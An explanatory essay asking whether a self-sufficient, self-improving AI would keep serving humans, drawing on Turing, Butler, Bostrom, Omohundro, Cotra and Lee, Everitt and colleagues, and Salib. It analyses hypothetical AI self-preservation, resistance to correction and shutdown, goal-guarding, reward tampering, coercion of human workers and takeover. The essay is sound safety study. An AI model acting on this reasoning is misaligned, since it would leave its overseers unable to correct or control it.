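# Would a self-sufficient, self-improving machine intelligence have reason to keep serving humans?

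## What the question asks

A machine intelligence is self-sufficient if it could keep itself running without human help, and self-improving if it can make itself, or a successor, more capable. No AI system today is self-sufficient, and the systems that help build better ones do so under human direction. Mathematicians and philosophers have asked since the 1950s how a machine with both abilities would treat the people who made it. People would be the weaker party, because the machine would need nothing from them and they might not understand it well enough to overrule it. Whether it would have a reason to keep working for them depends on its goals and on what else it could do, and both may change as it rebuilds itself.

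The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the matter in two talks in 1951. In one, which Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines "in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that the species should still feel greatly humbled. Turning off the power would work only while people control the supply. In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

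I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, came closer to the present question. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people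 ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Under that condition, people would control the machine by a method they had learned from it, so their control would depend on its willingness to give them an effective one. Good applied the condition only to the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. We can therefore conclude little about the later machines from the docility of the first.

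### Serving, sparing and trading

Serving means acting to bring about what people want, and it includes accepting their corrections. The second half is the demanding part. Imagine a machine that runs every hospital superbly and will not let anybody alter its treatment policy. It looks after people, perhaps better than they could look after themselves, but it does not serve them, because it has stopped leaving decisions to them. Leaving decisions to people, up to and including the decision to switch the machine off, is deference, and a machine that serves must have a good deal of it. (People also disagree with one another about what they want. That would be a problem even with a perfectly willing machine, and it is a separate one.)

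A machine spares people if it leaves them alive with enough to live on, whether or not it does anything they ask. For example, a government that creates a wildlife reserve spares the animals inside without taking instructions from them. For a machine with the resources of a solar system, sparing humanity might take a tiny fraction of what it has. Serving humanity could require far more, since people may ask for a lot and may ask the machine to stop doing what it would rather do.

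A machine trades with people, rather than serving them, if it gives them something in return for something it values more. It may fill their orders as promptly and exactly as a servant would, but only as long as they have something to offer, and they would not expect to be able to shut it down.

Most arguments that a machine would keep serving humans support only one of these weaker conclusions. If both sides gain from exchange, the machine has reason to trade with people. If it gives up almost nothing by leaving people alone, it has reason to spare them. Fondness for people would give it reason to do more than either, but it might still overrule them, as parents overrule small children. A world in which machines spare humanity is still enormously better than one in which they do not, and plenty of people might settle for it, but they would have no say in what came next.

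### What it is for a machine to have a reason

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anybody feels an urge to file one, but most people do because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of other things they want. A machine can likewise pursue a goal relentlessly without feeling anything, and Bostrom uses the example to warn against picturing its instrumental goals as cravings.

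With that distinction in hand, "having a reason to serve" gets a fairly plain meaning: serving does better by the machine's final goals than the best alternative open to it. In symbols, let U measure how well an outcome meets those goals, and let A be the set of courses of action the machine could take. The machine has a reason to serve when

E[U | serve] > E[U | a] for every other course a in A,

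where E stands for the expected value, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It is not enough that serving does the machine some good. Something else may do it more good.

Another of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose it runs in a data centre that people power and repair. If it does the work they ask for, they let it use the spare capacity, and it calculates a trillion digits a year. If it refuses, they switch it off and it calculates none. Now suppose it acquires its own power stations and repair robots, enough to withstand any attempt to stop it. Serving still yields a trillion digits a year, but refusing and using the whole data centre for pi yields ten trillion. The machine no longer has a reason to serve, because refusing is now workable, even though its goal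 and any opinion it has of people are unchanged. Bostrom similarly argues that a machine may promote human welfare for as long as that is the best way to get its decimals, but once it expects to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

Good behaviour while a machine depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A machine whose final goal is to serve people and one whose final goal is to calculate pi might behave identically while people control the electricity. The pi machine might even be more helpful, if it understood how much depended on its reputation.

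This definition of a reason is deliberately minimal. It assumes a system that acts on its goals fairly consistently, which is an idealisation, and a machine might also serve humans out of something more like habit. Many philosophers use "reason" in a stronger sense, in which anyone capable of thought has a reason to refrain from cruelty, whatever their goals are. Machines might have such reasons too, but these would affect what a machine does only if recognising them moved it to act, and philosophers dispute whether recognition alone could do that.

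### Self-sufficiency and self-improvement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave a usable definition of self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. It applies to a population of AI systems together with their physical infrastructure: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead.

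This is a demanding requirement. The systems would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings just to keep running. They could start to multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would also need the robots for this work to be in place already. If AI systems could run a power station but people still ran all of them, the machines might not have the robots they needed if everyone suddenly died. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks the threshold is close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI may never reach it.

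Self-sufficiency is also different from power. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over the world, and keep control of it, while still relying on people for key physical tasks. People would then have lost power but would still be needed.

Self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself, or a successor, more capable. This may or may not change its goals. *Recursive* self-improvement usually refers to the extreme case, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, and the successor then does the same.

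Self-sufficiency and self-improvement do not imply each other. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. If every copy follows the same fixed design, the probes are self-sufficient but never improve. A model in a data centre, by contrast, might rewrite its own training code and produce a better successor every month while still depending on human crews to run the turbines and human-run factories to supply the chips. It would stop running within days if those people died. In practice, one property may well lead to the other. Cotra expects that a self-sufficient AI population would quickly train far more capable systems, and she left this out of her definition only to keep the threshold minimal. Still, the two properties could undermine a machine's reason to serve humans in different ways. Self-sufficiency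 changes what the machine can do without endangering its own survival, whereas self-improvement can change both that and what the machine is trying to achieve.

Of the two capacities, only self-improvement shows visible beginnings. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase that May, up from low single digits before February 2025. On a standard exercise, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold gain in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's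 performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. These are a company's figures about its own product, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. It wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and said that people still choose the goals and judge which results to trust.

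### Two theses about goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. As Bostrom stated it, almost any final goal could in principle belong to a mind that is brilliant, dim or anything in between. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could use that skill to count grains of sand as readily as to cure disease. He allowed some marginal exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals a given machine will have, or how hard it would be to give a machine the goals its makers intend. It also implies that a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to serve people is just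 as possible as one whose final goal is to calculate pi.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same instrumental goals are useful for very different final goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference. The paper lists "drives", tendencies that he expected to be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't play chess when it is off, and it breaks into other machines and takes what it can, because more computers mean more or better chess. Bostrom put the thesis more cautiously. He argued that certain things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range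 of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources, and goal-content integrity, or goal preservation, which is acting to keep one's present final goals from being changed. How far the thesis applies to the machines that people will actually build is contested.

Together, the theses imply that intelligence alone gives a machine no reason to serve, and that a machine with some unrelated goal may have reasons to escape human control. They do not imply that every machine would. A machine devoted to serving humans would also need to survive and have resources, and would have reason to protect its devotion from tampering.

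### The two tests

Anyone who proposes a reason for such a machine to serve people can put the proposal to two tests.

**Does the reason hold once the machine no longer needs people?** The test is whether serving humans would still advance the machine's goals better than the best alternative if people no longer supplied anything it needed, such as electricity, repairs, chips or permission, and could no longer threaten to switch it off. The pi machine fails this test. A reason to serve can also weaken well before the machine is fully self-sufficient, because a machine that expects to manage without people one day has cause to make that day come sooner.

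**Does the reason hold after the machine has changed itself?** A new version may have different goals, through an error or because its designer, by now a machine, chose them. Or it may have the same goals but see courses of action that its predecessor could not. Omohundro argued that a system would be very careful about changing itself, because a slight shift in its goals would make its whole future go badly, judged by its current goals. This motive to preserve its goals offers some protection, but the machine could still make mistakes, and it would preserve whatever goal it has at the time, including a wrong one.

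A proposal can pass one test and fail the other. A machine with a real final goal of serving people would not give it up just because it had built its own power stations, but it might lose that goal in a botched redesign. The pi machine might keep its goal through a thousand redesigns and still stop serving people once it no longer needed them.

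## Machines that still depend on people

The oldest argument that machines would treat people well is that the machines would need them. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, reports that he obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. He then wrote about it for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the paper signed "Cellarius", he applied Darwin's theory to watches and steam engines.

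### Butler's argument

Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant. People build the useful designs again and drop the rest, which acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, so he expected machines to become the superior race in time. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler wrote that we treat our animals kindly on the whole, and that machines would have as good a reason to be kind to us, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them, build new ones and dispose of the old. He argued that if Britain lost all its animals and all its foreign trade at once, a great many people would die, and that in the same way, "were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse".

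Even if every step holds, people end up serving the machines in Butler's picture, not the reverse. A farmer who feeds a horse and calls the vet still decides how many horses to keep and what they do all day. Being useful doesn't guarantee kind treatment either. Chickens outnumber people several times over because people find them useful, and a great many of them live in crowded sheds. Butler claimed that our use of meat had made animals happier on balance, though he may have been joking.

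Butler also acknowledged that the argument would hold only until machines could reproduce, because after that they would no longer need people for the survival of their kind. He promised that reproduction would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he admitted that machines might acquire the ability, since people would want them to have it. Machines were already making machines in 1863. Butler found none of this reassuring, and his letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine in the world.

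Nine years later Butler put the argument into a novel, *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have banned machinery. In the chapters called *The Machines*, the narrator translates the treatise that led to the ban. Its writer attributes the argument to people who are resigned to being overtaken and see no cause for worry so long as man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". He rejects their view without finding a fault in it, because he is horrified by the thought of anything surpassing his own race, however well it might treat them.

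Only one Erewhonian seriously answers the treatise. He argues that machines are detached limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people own together. A limb has no interests of its own, so the question of how it would treat its owner once it no longer needed him doesn't arise. This account fits spades well, but it is less convincing for a machine that chooses its own means and could design its own successor.

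The treatise also points out that people depend on machines. It warns that a sudden end to steam power would cause anarchy, because the population has grown to a size that only machines can feed. This weakens people's bargaining position, because their threat to stop supplying the machines is credible only to the extent that they could survive carrying it out.

### Care that lasts as long as usefulness

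Biologists call a relationship mutualism when both species gain from it, even if the two are very unequal. People could probably wipe out the honeybee, but beekeepers shelter bees, feed them in bad seasons and treat them for parasites, because bees pollinate crops and would be expensive to replace. Wild animals have similar arrangements. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys and mostly leave alone the young, which would be easy prey, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents when the monkeys are around.

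A much stronger party can have a selfish reason to look after a weaker one. How good that reason is depends on what a substitute would cost. Suppose a fruit grower can have an orchard pollinated by hired bees for $10,000 a season or by small drones for $50,000. The grower hires the bees, and would pay up to $40,000 more to keep them healthy before the drones became the better buy. If the price of the drones falls to $5,000, it is no longer worth spending anything on the bees, even though they pollinate as well as before and the grower has nothing against them.

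A defender of Butler could add that a far-sighted machine would keep people in case they proved useful later. Bees were useful to farmers long before anyone understood pollination, and a machine might reasonably worry that it had overlooked some similar use for us. Extinction can't be undone, so keeping the option open has some value. But a few thousand people might be enough for that, or perhaps just stored DNA and a good library. The argument is therefore at most a reason to spare some people, and they would not need to be free.

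### What the machines would have to do for themselves

Butler's remark about mankind ceasing resembles Ajeya Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, in which every human drops dead. Applying the test means listing everything people now do to keep the machines running.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra traces the work needed to keep AI systems running, from the power grid back to the quartz mine. Even a population of AI systems that never grew would eventually need all of it, because chips wear out. The lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, would need servicing and spare parts. The mines would need diggers and roads. Without people, robots would have to do all of this work, and also work in the factories that make robots.

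Growing would be harder for the systems than staying the same size. They would have to replace depleted deposits and unsustainable power sources, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can disable power grids. Cotra thinks they would need to go well beyond human science, and that their hardware might eventually be microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours out of common elements like carbon and oxygen. She says today's systems have nothing like these abilities.

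It is also hard to say where the list ends. Clara Collier, who chaired Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee, pointed out that the industries that supply AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, and that nobody has much incentive to train an AI system on each of the thousands of obscure jobs upstream. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could learn unfamiliar work as they encountered it.

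Software that can copy itself is still far from self-sufficient. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of self-replication, tested whether eight language models could make running copies of themselves in a controlled setting, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. Some of the tasks were easy, since copies on the same computer counted, not only copies on a neighbouring one. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to spread and then runs on the computers it has infected. He calls it self-sustaining, and it is in the sense that nobody has to operate it, but people built those computers and keep the electricity on. If everyone died, the copies would stop when the power did. Copying matters more for control, because a program with copies in a thousand places is hard to switch off. People might therefore lose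 the ability to stop a machine long before it could do without them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots, because Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

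In the debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether today's humanoid robots are limited more by their bodies or their brains. Lee thinks good enough bodies are a long way off, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to lift something without crushing it. Engineers may not yet be able to record what a hand feels with sensors, let alone train a machine on the recordings. Cotra suspects that the brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

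Lee also worries about upkeep. A human body can work for decades on food and rest, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. He had seen something similar with Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunches along the pavement. They already worked well when he visited them at a Virginia university six years earlier, and he wrote then that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots are not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin margins slowed them down. He thinks that for most factory work it will stay cheaper to bolt a simple machine to the floor and pay a person to do the last 1% of the job.

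Machines may also depend on people for tacit knowledge, the know-how that textbooks leave out. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers each know the settings that keep one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on that work, since automating it is profitable. She added that more capable systems might learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading the available material and doing the job badly at first.

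The replies seem right to me only if one reads Lee's example as a story about sudden loss, and Cotra expects nothing so sudden.

She imagines years in which AI systems work alongside the people who have the know-how. Lee also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if the world's machines had bigger knobs. His point about upkeep is harder to answer, because the need for upkeep limits how many robots can work at once. If factories make P robots a year and each lasts L years, the number in service settles at P × L. At ten million robots a year, the workforce would be 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week.

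Robot production is still far from ten million a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. The tightest limit on making more is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's speed into the force that moves a joint. Current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if each had elaborate hands. If demand takes off at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures don't rule out Cotra's ten years, but they leave little room for robots that break down often.

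Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, and they leave out robots building robots, which could speed up production considerably. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This estimate applies only once such an economy exists, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how long it would take to build one. Cotra also thinks very capable AI systems might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades too.

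Hiroshi Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) has the most systematic list of what self-sufficiency requires. It names 21 technologies, from self-repair and spare parts to energy supply and ethical judgment. Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked language models to rate how hard each would be to achieve with full human support, with remote support and with none. In most runs, the models rated self-replication and acquiring resources among the hardest. He concluded that, at the current level of technology, AI systems would probably need more than a century to become independent without human help, and that such help could greatly shorten that time.

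The estimate of a century deserves little weight, because the models were repeating common sense from 2023 or earlier, and one of two runs with Google's Gemini reversed the pattern, rating the technologies easiest for machines alone in space. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the ratings too far. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* puts a self-sustaining machine industry away from Earth at several decades to a century. It says the difficulty lies in robotics and precision supply chains, since Mars has most of the raw materials. The list of technologies is more useful than the dates because it shows how many different things machines would have to do without people.

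### A workforce with earpieces

Machines could need people's manual labor long after they stopped needing people's knowledge. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee agreed that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped that people would not put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand, because people would have to be on site wherever they were needed, whether to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, or help a machine at a mine in Chile.

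Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and wants someone to count them properly and track the number as it falls. Even forty million would be only about 0.5% of the world's population. Everyone else would have some indirect protection, because these workers eat food that other people grow. The workers might also stop working if the machines harmed their families, but the machines could also hold those families hostage.

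A machine that needs human labour does not need the workers to be willing. Its dependence gives people power over it only if they can withhold that labour, which would be easier for tens of millions of workers spread over many countries than for a few hundred in one compound. Cotra pointed out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Yamakawa also worries about forced labour, although he thinks that people might readily accept the arrangement if the machines' knowledge made their lives better. Butler's resigned Erewhonians expected to be ruled by the machines with a rod of iron, but also to be better fed.

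The workers that AI systems depend on could be building their own replacements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could design robots and manage the human workers who make them until the robots could sustain their own growth.

### How long the reason lasts

Dependence gives a machine a reason to serve people only as long as it needs them. That need may end gradually. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three stages in the automation of any industry. At "adequacy", machines can just about keep producing without people, even if they do it badly. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the industry down more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the industry would do better without people, just as a chess computer gains nothing from a human partner.

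A barely self-sufficient AI population would have reached adequacy in producing AI. It could survive without people, but it might lose most of its output if they disappeared, so it would still have good reason to keep them. In Cotra's account, once AI reaches supremacy, people are no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food. The argument of Butler's Erewhonians requires only that people be profitable, so it could still hold when AI becomes self-sufficient but fail at supremacy. Cotra expects AI research to pass through all three stages within about five years, and the production of chips, power and robots to follow as companies deploy AI and build enough machines for it to operate. If Lee is right about robots, production will take far longer.

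A machine need not wait for this to happen. The more it gives up by depending on people, the more it stands to gain by ending the dependence. The machine that calculates pi, for example, gets a trillion digits a year by serving people and could get ten trillion if it had its own power stations and robots. If it spent five years of its spare capacity designing them, it would give up five trillion digits. Once they were running, it would gain nine trillion digits a year and make up the loss in under seven months.

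A machine working towards self-sufficiency might not even have to hide it. Butler expected people to give machines the power to reproduce because they would profit from it, and Cotra similarly expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay machines' self-sufficiency to keep the bargaining power that its physical labour provides. But he recognises that a machine intent on surviving would have reason to resist, and that the delay could turn a useful partnership into a conflict.

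A machine that depends on people still has reason to serve them after its goals change. If it were redesigned to pursue a goal about prime numbers instead of pi, it would still need the electricity that people supply. In this respect, dependence is a more durable reason than the machine's good intentions, which a botched redesign could suddenly remove. But dependence weakens as the machine becomes more capable, because a more capable successor could learn the tacit knowledge faster and design robots that last longer, or move to hardware that is easier to make.

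Cotra notes that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be destroying themselves too. This would deter a machine that had to keep running to achieve its goal, like the pi machine, but not one that wanted to bring about a single event and did not care whether it was still running afterwards.

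## A machine built to serve that can rewrite itself

Suppose engineers build a machine whose final goal is to serve people. Having its own power stations would give it no reason to stop serving them, but rewriting itself could change that goal.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their goals from modification. Suppose the machine meets 100 million requests a year and is choosing between two redesigns. One would double its abilities and leave its goal alone. The other would make it ten times as able but change its goal to calculating pi. The machine can only judge them by its present goal, which is to meet requests. With doubled abilities it would meet 200 million a year. The other redesign would have it calculate trillions of digits of pi but meet no requests, so the machine rejects it.

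In the AGI-08 talk, Omohundro added that a self-improving system would want to clarify its goals. A machine that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much it values each. It can record this as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A servant faces far more conflicts than a games machine. Two patients may need the same bed, or a man may ask for cigarettes the day after asking for help to quit. The makers can't have said how to weigh every pair of requests, so the machine would settle many of these conflicts itself, and then guard its own answers as carefully as anything the makers put in.

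### A slightly wrong goal

Suppose the engineers trained the machine on the ratings people gave it after each job, and it learned to please people rather than to do what they want. It would behave almost the same either way while people could check its work, but it would tell them a comforting lie or drug them if that were an easier way to please them.

The engineers notice and offer a correction. The machine compares its future with and without the correction, just as it compared the two redesigns. The corrected version would sometimes tell people things they hate to hear, so it would please fewer of them, and the correction scores worse by the machine's present goal. The machine may fully understand that its makers meant something else, but that knowledge doesn't raise the correction's score.

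Omohundro's argument implies that a machine would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one, so its makers would need to get the goal right before the machine could resist them. One way around this is to make accepting corrections part of the goal. That would give the machine a reason to let engineers change it, which a goal of pleasing people alone does not include.

### Which agents keep their goals

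Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for cases in which it fails. In their model, each action affects the world and sets the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (also between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which overstates what a real machine could do, so if this agent leaves its goal alone, a less able one will too.

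Everitt and colleagues compared three ways in which an agent might value its future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts that a changed self will choose differently.

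Write u₁ for the present utility function, u₂ for the next one, and h₁, h₂ and so on for the history up to each step. The hedonistic agent maximises

E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

and the other two maximise

E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …].

The ignorant and realistic agents differ only in the predictions behind the E.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a machine that serves people well scores 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 8. It could rewrite its utility function to give a score of 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to work, and from the second step on its service would score only 0.1 a step under the original utility function.

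| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent takes the 10, the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that types in its moves and finds that the interface also accepts a command to set the program's utility to 1. A hedonistic program types the command. At worst, it then cares only about surviving so that nobody can change the setting back, but it might just as well not mind being switched off. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, so it may wreck its own goal by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that its successor would stop trying to win at chess and counts that as a loss.

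The proof for the realistic agent starts by supposing that its present choice is the best one by its original utility function. If the agent picked a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation, its expected score would fall, so the choice would not have been the best. The successor must therefore choose well too, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's successor. Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent will not rewrite its goal if it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and proved that every best policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, such as running faster.

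This supports Omohundro, but only for agents that foresee what a change will do and judge it by their present goal. The model assumes both abilities and perfect optimisation. Engineers who train a neural network don't write down how it values its future, so they can't simply choose the realistic kind of agent.

Even a realistic agent could serve people poorly. Everitt and colleagues warn that if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to change it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning, because later versions would otherwise pursue different goals. It would then keep acting on what it thought people wanted when it stopped. The proof also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. A chess program that keeps its goal might still hack the scoreboard, and a machine that measures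 its service by a survey might fill in the survey itself.

### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against Omohundro and Bostrom's view that rationality requires a machine to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to machines with any goal. They argue that a machine that drops its goal has not failed to take suitable means to any goal it still has.

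In one of their examples, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day the wall is half finished, but she no longer wants it blue, so leaving it unfinished is not irrational. On the first day she had the goal and was working towards it, so she doesn't seem to have been irrational then either.

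The obvious objection, which Southan and his co-authors call the delay objection, is that Marian went wrong when she left the button alone. They accept that it is normally irrational to give up means one will need later, as Marian would if she threw away the paint. But they make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, painting it is no longer her goal and she has not failed at anything.

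In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic replied that Marian is irrational because she neglects a necessary means while she still has the goal, which she does on the first day. Failing to reach the goal wouldn't make her irrational, the critic argued, since people often fail through bad luck. This fits the ordinary definition, given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012), that people are instrumentally irrational when they fail to take necessary and effective means to their ends. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking should stop buying cigarettes now, while the decision stands.

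Southan denied other critics' charge that the paper described only very short-sighted agents, or the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues. He agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful, and he did not predict that machines would drop theirs. He claimed only that instrumental rationality does not forbid dropping a goal. One critic answered that AI systems will probably judge the future by their present goals, because people do, present systems seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but it is a claim about the machines people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a claim that held even for a completely alien intelligence.

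Gallow takes a position between the two in *Instrumental Divergence*. Using decision theory, he found that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that preserve those desires, though this bias is much weaker than a guarantee.

The critics have the stronger argument if a goal is a measure of outcomes, as it is in the definition of a reason used here. Dropping the goal is then another action to judge by that measure, and it leads to a bad outcome for Marian's wall. But Southan, Ward and Semler are right that an agent might have a different kind of goal. A machine could want people to be well served in fifty years, whatever it wants by then. Or it could aim to serve people only for as long as it has that aim, which would give it no reason to keep the aim. Intelligence alone would not turn the second machine into the first, so the makers would have to build in a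 concern for what happens to people later.

### The successor as a rival

A machine that wants to keep its goal might refuse to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor would threaten them just as a more capable AI threatens people. Salib starts from the standard premises about the threat AI poses to people, including that alignment, getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard.

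Salib thinks a machine would not find it much easier to give its successor the same goal, because it can copy only its objective function, the formula that scored it during training. Trained systems often end up with a different goal that merely went along with a high score. In one experiment, an AI scored points for opening chests, each of which took one key. Keys were scarce in training. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproduction, but few people would agree to starve in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

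Salib applies this to a machine that makes paper clips. Training might lead it to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same formula, the successor might discover that casting is quicker and come to value casting instead. The successor would be an improvement by the formula, but a powerful machine that values casting would be a disaster for the first machine's goal. The first machine can't copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal exists only as a pattern in billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read. In the same way, a machine that had really learned to serve people might train a successor on the same ratings and get one whose only goal is good ratings.

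Salib says that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: self-improvement, recognizing the risk of self-improvement, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. If it can recognize the risk before it can align an improved version, it waits. Salib rates the danger to people in that case as low, or as moderate if the AI had already begun to improve itself before it recognized the risk. If it can align an improved version before it recognizes the risk, it never has reason to wait and improves itself as far as it can, and Salib rates the danger as high.

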